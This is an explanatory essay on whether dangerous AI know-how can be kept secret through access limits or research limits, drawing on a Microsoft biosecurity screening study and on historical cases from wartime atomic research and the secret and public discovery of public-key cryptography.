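# Keeping dangerous AI know-how secret: limiting access, limiting research areas, and why both are hard to maintain

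## The know-how at issue and two ways of keeping it from spreading

AI know-how is knowledge that lets someone build or use an AI capability. It may be in a paper, code, a trained model, a model's answers or a person's skills. Some of it could help people do great harm, and there are two ways to keep that part from spreading, either by limiting who may have it or by stopping anyone from producing it. Scientists, companies and governments tried both in atomic physics, cryptography and biology before trying them in AI, and both have been hard to maintain.

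A finding at Microsoft is an example of such know-how. Firms that make DNA to order screen those orders to keep people from buying the genes for a poison. In late 2023 a team under Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began studying that screening. The team found that AI tools for designing proteins could rework a dangerous protein such as ricin until the screening software missed it. Microsoft kept the study confidential for about two years and published it in the journal *Science* on 2 October 2025.

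By then a fair number of people knew. The page for Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists contributors from the research contractor Battelle, the DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). According to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*, DNA companies around the world had received a patch after ten months of discreet work. The worry was that someone outside this group, with similar tools and the same question, might have reached the same answer alone. It is unclear how bad that would have been. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reported that nobody had made any of the redesigned proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would be toxic.

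### The forms know-how takes

The smallest form of this know-how is an idea. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, discusses algorithmic insights, the techniques and design ideas that make AI systems more capable or cheaper to build. Some, such as a new way of phrasing prompts or a trick for tuning a model, can be explained in a few sentences of ordinary conversation. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, is among the most valuable insights in the field, yet experts at RAND's workshop thought an idea like it could leak through an overheard phone call.

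The code for a complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines, which is more than anyone can memorise but still only a megabyte or two of text. A thief needs access to a machine that holds the code, but can then copy it in a few seconds.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model, but the files are large. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, Willison (2026) put the download at 1.56 terabytes for 2.8 trillion parameters, about ten billion times the size of a longish sentence. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes roughly three and a half hours. A watchful security team could notice a transfer that long, but the time would hardly hinder someone with permission to copy the files.

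Each of a model's outputs is small, and a user can copy it by asking a question and saving the reply. The reworked protein sequences in Microsoft's project were outputs of this kind. A rival who collects enough outputs can train a second model on them, a method called distillation, and so acquire some of the first model's ability without access to its weights.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. It spreads when people move or work side by side for long enough, not by copying files, so it is usually the slowest form of know-how to spread. The usefulness of the other forms also depends on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with the computers, data and engineering talent to carry it out.

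These forms overlap. The same training recipe can exist in code, in an internal document and in its developers' memories, and a spy can target any of the three. Weights reveal part of the design that produced them. Sometimes a developer releases nearly everything together. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter its weights. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported that Moonshot AI released the weights with a detailed technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure.

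A thief also gains different things from weights and from insights. Stolen weights give him a working model at once. A stolen insight doesn't, but he can apply it to every model he trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. Someone who had stolen it before publication would have gained a lasting advantage in building models.

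### Access limits and research limits

An access limit is a rule or barrier that restricts who may have or use existing know-how. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes one that the team set up when it published its work. IBBIS holds the data and code in tiers according to how hazardous they are. Researchers who want access give their name, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant it.

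Access limits come in degrees. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) describes a scale of availability that runs from the idea alone through pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-plain language), a detailed paper, the training data, the trained model and the source code to a ready-made product. The less researchers release, the more skill an outsider needs to fill in the rest. A developer can also let people use a model without giving them a copy. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) discusses this "structured access", in which customers query a model through an interface and never receive enough information to build an altered version.

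A research limit is a rule or agreement against doing a line of work, so that nobody produces the know-how. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, survey proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above the human level across most domains. One proposal is to create review boards, modelled on those that oversee medical and social research at universities, that could supervise AGI projects, cut their funding or ban them completely. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred what he called fine-grained relinquishment, which forbids a few dangerous aspects of a technology but allows general work on it to continue. Kembery argues that the safest way to handle hazardous information is sometimes never to fund its discovery.

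Some measures limit both research and access. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) includes a scheme under which high-risk organisations submit their results to an authority before publishing them. The authority checks that nobody has done forbidden work, which makes the scheme part of a research limit. But the know-how already exists by the time of the check, so refusing publication would work as an access limit. Another example is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which sorts restricted research into a controlled class and a prohibited one.

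A research limit hinders science much more than an access limit does, but *The Closing Window* (2026) gives one reason to go that far. Once a developer has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, outsiders can hardly verify that every copy is gone, and containing the model then means policing all the hardware that could run it. Policing training is much easier. This argument is strong for weights, which nobody can recall once they are out, but it doesn't settle whether a research limit would hold, and earlier writers doubted it. Sotala and Yampolskiy report the objections that a ban only drives a technology to other countries and that no clear line separates safe from dangerous AI research. They favoured regulation in general but found no precedent for permanently giving up a general, multi-use technology.

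### Information hazards

Much of the vocabulary for these questions comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the actual or potential spread of "(true) information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Bostrom expressly sets aside how the harms compare with the benefits, so the definition does not imply that anyone should suppress the information.

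He then distinguishes several ways that information can lead to harm. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard doesn't require such details. A well-prepared developer may need only the idea of a fission bomb, and a demonstration that one is possible may help as much as a blueprint. An attention hazard can arise even from published facts, when someone points out which of them matter. The Microsoft project posed all three hazards: the sequences were data, the possibility of evading the screening was an idea, and an article in *Science* was bound to draw attention. The tiers at IBBIS protect the data but not the idea, which the article made public.

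Secrecy can backfire, because an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may conclude that the secret is valuable and look harder. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir that became a bestseller after the Thatcher government tried to ban it. Withholding details also makes research harder to check. The Tech reported that *Science* turned down the Microsoft team's first submission because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers who want to measure how much AI helps people make biological or chemical weapons risk breaking security laws or treaties, so they often test harmless stand-in tasks. Much of the other relevant data is classified. Secrecy therefore makes it harder to measure the danger that justifies it.

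*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for hazardous information can become a cover for selective opacity. It proposes a review committee for each decision and a public log that records the kind of material withheld, the signatories, and a date for revisiting the decision.

### Knowledge as a scarce input

In *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin and Denkenberger take up Berglas's suggestion to find a scarce "commodity" without which nobody can create AI, and restrict access to it. Their candidates are supercomputers, programmers, chip factories, the internet, electricity and "knowledge about AI creation". They judged chip factories the rarest, with about 200 in the world, but conceded that existing computers might well be enough to create AI. They also thought any such restriction would need a global authority.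 Berglas, who had proposed outlawing more powerful hardware, later told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer believed such a ban could work.

Knowledge differs from the other items on that list. A chip factory stands in one place, and a government can count the chips it makes. A country that sells a chip no longer has it, but someone whose idea is copied still has the idea, and other people can discover it independently. Knowledge therefore stays scarce only as long as people prevent others from copying or rediscovering it.

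Know-how can also substitute for the other inputs. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computation that language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, two years of other people's insights have the same effect as an eightfold increase in computing power. A limit on chips will therefore become less effective over time if it isn't paired with limits on know-how. This is consistent with *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), which concludes that export controls and similar tools can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently.

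### Different motives, different secrets

The most familiar reason for wanting a limit is fear of misuse by criminals, terrorists or careless people. The secret is usually something specific, such as a genetic sequence, a software flaw or a way around a model's safeguards. Vetted access, which means use only by people or organisations that the holder has checked, suits this motive well. For example, a biosecurity committee can give a hazardous file to a scientist it knows with little added risk.

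Loss of control is the risk that an advanced AI system will act in ways its makers did not intend and cannot stop. Vetting does little to reduce this risk, because a well-meaning laboratory with excellent engineers is the sort of place that might build such a system. Preventing it through secrecy would mean withholding the know-how for making AI more capable in general, even from the most reputable developers. For this reason, *The Closing Window* extends the case for restraint to weaker systems that could speed up AI research.

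In a national rivalry, a government wants its own firms to have the know-how and a hostile state to go without it. Bostrom calls the danger of an enemy gaining such information an enemy hazard. He shows that this motive can lead a government to limit research as well as access. Suppose a country is far ahead in military technology, and its secrets leak faster as its lead grows. More research then barely extends the lead and mostly speeds both sides towards more destructive weapons, so the country may do best to hold back its own scientists, even without a treaty.

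Finally, companies want to keep their recipes from competitors while selling the results to as many customers as possible. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) sets limits that are almost purely commercial. It grants the weights and training code to anyone, free of charge. But as Willison noted, a business that sells access to models must first sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if its corporate group takes in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months. These terms protect Moonshot's revenue from large hosting firms. They do almost nothing to prevent misuse, since a malicious individual can download the same files as everyone else.

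### Four questions for every case

To compare such different attempts at secrecy, one can ask what people withheld in each case, from whom, how long the secrecy lasted, and what ended it.

People may withhold much less than the word "secret" suggests, since a developer can lock up the weights and publish the idea. Whom they withheld it from shows their motive and whether the barrier was aimed at the right people. An access limit lasts only until the people it should exclude have the know-how, even if the official rule remains in place for years afterwards. A research limit lasts until someone does the work. The record is also biased because, as Hagendorff observes, not much can be known about what is not publicly known, so the best-kept secrets are the most likely to be missing.

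Secrecy can end through a leak or theft, which better security might have prevented. It can also end when an outsider discovers the withheld know-how independently, which security cannot prevent. Sometimes the holders end the secrecy themselves, as Horvitz's team did after about two years, when the patch was already in place and a committee still controlled access to the most sensitive files.

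## Atomic research, 1939 to 1979

In January 1939 physicists around the world learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each fission released two or more neutrons, those could split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about such a reaction since 1933. He now tried to persuade his colleagues not to publish the key measurements, so that Nazi Germany would not learn of them.

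### Szilard's appeal

In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart reconstructed the episode from letters, cables and interviews. Szilard had proposed a similar scheme in Britain in 1935, under which physicists in a few friendly countries would share dangerous results privately and publish none of them. British physicists thought the chain reaction he had in mind was unworkable and found the idea of secrecy alien. In New York he also failed to persuade Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that a cable would follow if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Weeks passed without one, and in March Joliot-Curie's group announced in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

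The Columbia physicists found the same thing independently at about the same time. German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, and within days Fermi reluctantly agreed to ask the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold back the Columbia papers. Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, soon cabled a proposal to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr agreed to the plan, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

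The French refused in early April. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle, and his group needed publications to raise money for work on nuclear power. As far as the French knew, only two refugees loosely attached to the Columbia group were behind this unprecedented pact, so they expected others to break it. They also thought the news was already public, because an American press service had reported in February that a team in Washington had seen neutrons from uranium. That team had seen only a sparse by-product of fission, too weak to sustain a chain reaction.

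Columbia then released its own papers, ending the embargo after about a month. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the article convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. It prompted George Thomson to warn the British government, and German physicists wrote to two of their ministries. Weart thinks the plan nearly succeeded. But it had a serious weakness, because any one of the few laboratories able to do the experiment could end the secrecy for all the others.

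### Censorship by committee

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American scientists mostly continued. In February 1940 Szilard withheld his paper on how to build a reactor, and he persuaded others, one at a time, to withhold theirs. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Turner did not realise that he had described the easiest route to a bomb. He delayed the paper at Szilard's urging.

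In June, however, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of that process but had not seen its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a system in which journal editors sent papers on fission to his committee. The committee released the harmless ones and circulated the rest among a limited number of researchers. Breit promised the authors eventual publication with the original date, so that they would not lose credit. Within weeks he had imposed full censorship on American fission research without government involvement. The *Physical Review* did not print the paper announcing plutonium until several months after the bombing of Nagasaki, according to a magazine extract in karvind's *When Scientific Publishing was Withheld*.

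Breit's scheme resembled the one that had failed a year earlier, but circumstances had changed. France was collapsing, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. Breit also needed agreement from the journals of only one country.

### The graphite measurement

The best-known paper that physicists withheld in 1940 concerned graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found from measurements that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but gave way when George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, asked too.

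German scientists later measured carbon's neutron absorption themselves, got a much higher figure than Fermi's, and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the United States might restrict AI, quotes a version of this story from a history of security classification.

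The strongest challenge comes from Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), who translated the German reports and recalculated the results with modern data in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured how far neutrons travelled through a ball of Siemens graphite. From this they calculated an absorption of 9.2 millibarns (the unit expresses the chance of absorption as an area). To find how much of this came from impurities, Bothe burned some of the graphite and measured the ash, which accounted for only 1.7 millibarns. That left about 7.5 for the carbon, close to the 7.8 that a colleague had calculated as the most a reactor could tolerate, and Bothe concluded that graphite was unsuitable for a reactor.

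The missing factor was boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly and had escaped as the graphite burned. Fermi had met the same puzzle two weeks earlier, and it baffled the Americans too. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the boron within months. The German army knew about the impurity when it reviewed the project in February 1942, but still rejected graphite because it thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, in January 1940, and its steelmakers were short of coke of any kind. The Americans succeeded only after they found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania and manufacturers heated the graphite to about 3,000°C. Fermi used that graphite to achieve the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942.

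Fermi's secret figure was 3.0 millibarns, close to the modern value of 3.15, but Park and colleagues think he reached it through errors in his experiment. Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German project, had already predicted the same figure from theory. Publication might have given the Germans an earlier reason to suspect their graphite, and perhaps to keep working on it through 1941, but it would not have given them the coke. *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (Reed, 2025), a review of a recent history, lists poor coordination, low priority and limited resources among the causes of the German failure. The claim that one withheld measurement kept Germany from a reactor therefore looks weak.

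German secrecy may have done more than the American silence to preserve the error. The army passed reports only to those it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned directly of Hanle's finding. The American silence also affected friendly countries. According to Weart, British and Soviet scientists discounted carbon too, and seeing Fermi's figure might have changed their minds.

### What Flerov noticed

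The censorship also made the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov suspicious. In 1940 he had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own, a finding he and his co-author reported in the *Physical Review*. By 1942 he was a lieutenant in the Red Army. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts that he obtained recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet bomb project. The army recalled him from the front in 1943.

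Flerov was right, but the Soviet government had better evidence than missing articles. In *Bomb geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg trace the Kremlin's interest to intelligence reports about British and American work, which it received soon after the German invasion of June 1941. An archive's introduction to a letter by Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, credits both the scientists and the spies for the small programme that Stalin began in late 1942 or early 1943. So the silence probably did not start the Soviet project by itself. But while Breit's committee could hide what American physicists had found, it could not easily hide that they had all stopped publishing, and this enabled a well-informed outsider to work out that the secret existed. Secrecy can backfire in this way, as Bostrom described.

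### Compartments and spies

In 1942 the United States Army took over the effort to build an atomic bomb, which became the Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves. Groves relied on compartmentalization, which means dividing a secret so that each person sees only the part their job requires. A worker at a uranium plant might not know what the uranium was for.

Suppliers and staff could still guess what the work was for. Even before the army took over, Szilard had been asking the National Carbon company for graphite with as little boron as possible. He did not know that his contact there, Herbert MacPherson, had a doctorate in physics and understood why boron mattered. Park and colleagues found that the orders set off speculation inside the company.

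Compartmentalization gave little protection against Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee in the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. MacKenzie points out in *Knowing Machines* that Fuchs had worked closely on the plutonium bomb's core and its initiator (the part that starts the chain reaction). His own job therefore gave him the information a foreign government would most want. In June 1945, a month before the first test, he gave Soviet intelligence a sketch of the bomb with measurements and a detailed description. He was one of several sources. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a collection of extracts from a history of the hydrogen bomb, mentions a single batch of about 3,000 pages in 1944 and some 10,000 pages of reports in Soviet safes after the war.

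In August 1945 the US government itself published some of the secret in an official history, the Smyth Report, partly so that the public could debate the bomb and partly to forestall wild speculation. It described how to make the nuclear material and how the simpler type of bomb worked in principle, but left out implosion, the method used in the plutonium bomb. MacKenzie notes that the report and Fuchs's documents together gave Soviet scientists the confidence to pursue fewer approaches than the Americans had.

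### Information that is secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made atomic secrecy a permanent part of the law. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons. People call this information "born secret" because it is secret as soon as anyone produces it, whereas ordinarily an official has to decide that information is secret. A private citizen who worked out a bomb design without seeing a classified document could not lawfully publish it. The Act also ended wartime cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped to design the bomb.

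Such a law is aimed at outsiders who discover the know-how independently, and it can punish them for publishing. But it cannot be enforced against a foreign state, and the government cannot act until it learns of the discovery. The courts' decisions on cryptography bear on whether American law would allow the same treatment of AI research.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, set out to learn how much protection secrecy still gave. Four countries had tested atomic bombs by then, and officials wondered how hard it would be for the next, the "Nth country", to design one. A document collection from the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, describes the laboratory's work.

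The laboratory chose two physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates and had no experience with weapons. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Their task was to design a bomb powerful enough to affect a small country's foreign relations. They could use only published sources, unclassified help, and the laboratory's computers. When they wanted an experiment done, they described it in writing to a committee, and support staff ran it or worked out the result using openly available techniques. The committee also replied in writing, because its members feared that their facial expressions might give something away.

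The physicists considered a gun-type weapon, like the one dropped on Hiroshima, which fires one piece of uranium into another and would have taken them much less time to design. They chose plutonium implosion, in which explosives squeeze a core from all sides, because it offered more room for development and was a more interesting problem. They completed a first design by the end of 1965 and finished the final one a year later, after about three person-years of work. The laboratory gave them a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. Dobson later recalled being told that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about the size of the Hiroshima explosion. It was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aeroplane or a truck.

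*Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes the laboratory's report as saying that bomb design had essentially no secrets left. There are reasons to be a little more cautious. James Frank, who edited the report, did not think just any three physicists could have succeeded, since these three were in the top quarter of those with American doctorates. The Nuclear Museum notes that two Livermore critics reported calculations that disagreed with the design, though censors have removed most of their critique. Also, nobody built the bomb, because the rules excluded engineering and manufacturing problems.

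The born-secret rule also had odd effects on the experiment. The physicists needed security clearances because, under the Act, their own ideas became Restricted Data as soon as they had them. The Department of Energy still withholds the list of books and papers they used. All of them are published, but the list would show a would-be designer which ones matter.

### The Progressive case

In 1979 an American magazine, *The Progressive*, prepared to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. The bomb uses an atomic explosion to set off a second, larger one, and the exact arrangement was still officially secret. Morland had put his account together without access to classified documents. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and in March a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred publication.

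The lawsuit drew far more attention to the subject than the article would have. MacKenzie notes that it also confirmed some of Morland's guesses, since the government was very unlikely to sue over wrong ones. Defenders of free speech took up collecting information about the hydrogen bomb as a cause. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a mistakenly declassified report with detailed design information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library.

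In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons. The letter contained much of the same information as Morland's article. The government then dropped the case because there was no longer a secret to protect. The injunction had blocked the article for about six months, and *The Progressive* published it that November. No higher court ruled on whether the government could lawfully stop someone from publishing a born-secret idea.

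### Material and skill

If public sources were enough to design a bomb in the 1960s, something other than secrecy about the design must explain why so few countries have built one. The National Security Archive names access to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that fuels the explosion, as the main barrier. According to the Nth Country report, three physicists handled the design, but making the plutonium would have required a large reactor and processing plants costing about 60 million dollars, and then several hundred staff and about 10 million dollars a year. A government can also watch for mines, reactors and shipments of special equipment far more easily than for ideas. Mark and Scher cite the lack of publicised cases of terrorists with nuclear weapons as a possible success of secrecy, but control of fissile material would explain it equally well.

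The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that skill is also a barrier, because designers depend on tacit knowledge. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future head of Los Alamos, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. The laboratory eventually had a technical staff of around 3,000, largely because of practical problems such as casting explosives into precise shapes.

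MacKenzie and Spinardi then look at how long later programmes took, even when they had a design to copy:

| Country | Programme began | First atomic test | Began by copying a design |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | No |

The Soviet team had Fuchs's description, and the British team had some people who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs until his arrest. Both still took longer to build a bomb than the Americans had taken to invent it. According to the Soviet chief designer, Yuli Khariton, his staff still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if every designer retired without training a successor, the bomb would in a sense be uninvented, and a later generation would have to repeat much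 of the original work.

They acknowledge that these dates cannot separate the effect of skill from that of material, because every country on the list also had to produce its own uranium or plutonium. Two other cases separate them better. Livermore had American fissile material and access to the documents at Los Alamos, but its first two bombs, in 1953, both failed, partly because its designers had deliberately tried something new. Pakistan may be better evidence. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, cites news reports that China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, and says this hardly sped up its programme. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, costlier and more prone to early failure, but is unlikely to stop it.

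This barrier also weakens with time. Manufacturers build skills into machines that anyone can buy, and each country that succeeds shows others that the task is possible. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that a group willing to take shortcuts might build a crude bomb fairly quickly.

Both of these constraints also apply to AI, but more weakly. Mark and Scher compare advanced chips to fissile material, and training a leading model does take large numbers of them. But chips also have many harmless uses, and developers can rent them by the hour. More importantly, a trained model can be copied at almost no cost, whereas every new bomb needs its own fissile material.

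Tacit knowledge slows down someone who has stolen a training method, but probably less than it slowed the Soviet bomb designers. Much of the skill of training models is already built into software that anyone can download, and small experiments are quick and easy to hide. Tacit knowledge offers hardly any protection once a model's weights are stolen, because the thief then has the finished model, not just a design like the one Fuchs gave the Soviets.

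## Cryptography, and the law on classifying AI research

A new idea in cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, requires no uranium and hardly any tacit knowledge. A mathematician can find one with pencil and paper and explain it in a few pages, so a government that wants to keep it to itself can rely on little except secrecy. Britain hid one of the most important ideas in the field for almost 28 years, but outsiders found it after about five. The United States then spent more than two decades trying to limit the spread of strong encryption. Its courts had to decide whether publishing computer code counts as speech, and their rulings bear on whether the government could classify AI research.

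### Public keys

In conventional cryptography, the sender and receiver must agree on a secret key before they can exchange messages safely. Each pair of people needs its own key, so a network of a thousand people would need half a million keys, according to Diffie (1988) in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*. Public-key cryptography instead gives each person a matched pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the owner's private key can decrypt it. Singh, in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, compares the public key to an open padlock that Bob leaves at every post office. Alice can lock a box with it, but only Bob can open it. Bob can also sign a document by encrypting it with his private key, and anyone can then check the signature with his public key.

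The mathematical padlock must be an operation that is easy to do and very hard to undo, such as multiplying two large prime numbers. In RSA, the best-known version, the public key consists of *n*, the product of two secret primes, and a second number, *e*. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power *e*, divides by *n*, and sends the remainder. The receiver raises that remainder to a secret power, *d*, and divides by *n* again, and the new remainder is the original message. For example, if the primes are 3 and 11, *n* is 33, and *e* and *d* can be 3 and 7. The message 4 becomes 64, which leaves 31 when divided by 33, and 31 to the seventh power leaves 4. Anyone who knows the primes can easily calculate *d*, but the known methods of finding it without them take far too long if the primes are large enough.

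### Found in secret, found again in the open

James Ellis worked for the communications security branch of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone, including him, thought it obvious that two people could not communicate securely without first sharing a secret, so they had "no incentive to look for something so clearly impossible". Then he came across a wartime report from the Bell telephone company, which proposed that the person receiving a call should add noise to the line to drown out the speaker, and subtract the same noise at his own end. The scheme was impractical, but it needed no shared secret. Ellis wondered whether encryption could do the same, and one night in bed he proved within minutes that it could, at least in principle. His secret report of January 1970, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*,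 did not establish that anyone could build such a system.

GCHQ's mathematicians looked for a practical method for more than three years. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks, a number theorist who had just joined the agency, heard about the problem from his mentor one afternoon. He told the mathematics magazine Chalkdust that he had the basis of a method overnight (*In conversation with Clifford Cocks*). *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) sets it out in about a page. The method is a slight variant of RSA in which *n* also serves as the public power *e*.

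His friend and colleague Malcolm Williamson soon found another approach, which he described in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974). It required the message to cross the line three times. He later thought of a simpler method, in which two people start from the same publicly known number and each raises it to a secret power. They exchange the results, and each raises the number they receive to their own secret power. Both end up with the same number, which they can use as a key, and an eavesdropper who has seen only the exchanged results cannot easily work it out. Williamson wrote this up in August 1976 in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson, 1976). He gave an embarrassing reason for the delay, which was that he had come to doubt the whole theory because he could not prove that his method was secure.

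Outside the agency, Ralph Merkle proposed a way to agree on keys in public in the autumn of 1974, as work for a course at Berkeley. The lecturer could not understand the proposal, even after Merkle rewrote it, and Merkle dropped the course. Whitfield Diffie, working with Martin Hellman at Stanford, thought of the full idea of public and private keys in May 1975, and Hellman found the key exchange a year later. They published both in *New Directions in Cryptography* in November 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found RSA, named after their initials, in April 1977.

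| Idea | At GCHQ | In the open | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure messages without a shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Merkle, autumn 1974; Diffie, May 1975 | Almost 5 years to Merkle, 5 years and 4 months to Diffie |
| A practical method using prime numbers (RSA) | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years and 5 months |
| Key exchange | Williamson, after January 1974; written up August 1976 | Hellman, May 1976 | 2 years and 4 months at most |

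The last lag may be much shorter. Ellis says Williamson had the idea long before writing it down, but gives no date. In the written record, Hellman is three months ahead. Academics also found things GCHQ had missed. Ellis concedes that nobody in the closed community had anticipated Merkle and Hellman's scheme based on a packing puzzle, though the scheme turned out to be weak. His history doesn't mention digital signatures, which were half of the problem Diffie had set out to solve.

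GCHQ gained little from being first. It shared Cocks's method with allied agencies but decided, correctly in his view, that using it would cost too much. Williamson's note estimated that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key. Cocks learned of the MIT team's work from *Scientific American*. From then on, GCHQ's silence hid only the fact that it had been first. According to Singh, the agency was about to announce this in 1987, but the *Spycatcher* affair made it cautious. It waited until December 1997, a month after Ellis died.

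### The arithmetic of rediscovery

Such leads tend to be short because the expected wait for rediscovery falls as more teams search. If *n* outside teams are looking for a withheld idea and each finds it at a rate of *r* a year, their combined rate is *n* × *r*, and the expected wait for the first success is 1/(*n* × *r*) years. If *r* is 0.1, one team takes ten years on average, and twenty equally capable teams take six months.

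Actual waits vary widely around that average. The chance that a secret is still safe after *t* years is e^(−*nrt*), where e is about 2.718. A secret has a 61 per cent chance of lasting five years against one team with *r* = 0.1, and a 37 per cent chance against two. Against twenty, it has only a 14 per cent chance of lasting one year.

The formula assumes that the teams work independently, that they are equally good, that *r* stays constant, and that whoever finds the idea makes it known. Unequal teams are easy to handle by adding up their separate rates. Dependence is harder to handle, because teams that read the same papers will share blind spots, so twenty of them may behave more like five. Also, *r* usually rises as computers and the surrounding theory improve, so a secret may look safe for years until several people find it at almost the same time, as Merkle and Diffie did within a year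 of each other. Finally, some finders keep quiet, so anyone who judged the state of cryptography in 1974 from its journals would have missed GCHQ's work.

Nobody can measure *r* beforehand, but people who learn that something is possible will probably find it sooner. They stop wondering whether a failed attempt means the problem is insoluble. Their managers are more willing to pay for the work, and other teams join in, which raises *n* as well. If the news doubles *n* and triples *r*, the expected wait falls to a sixth.

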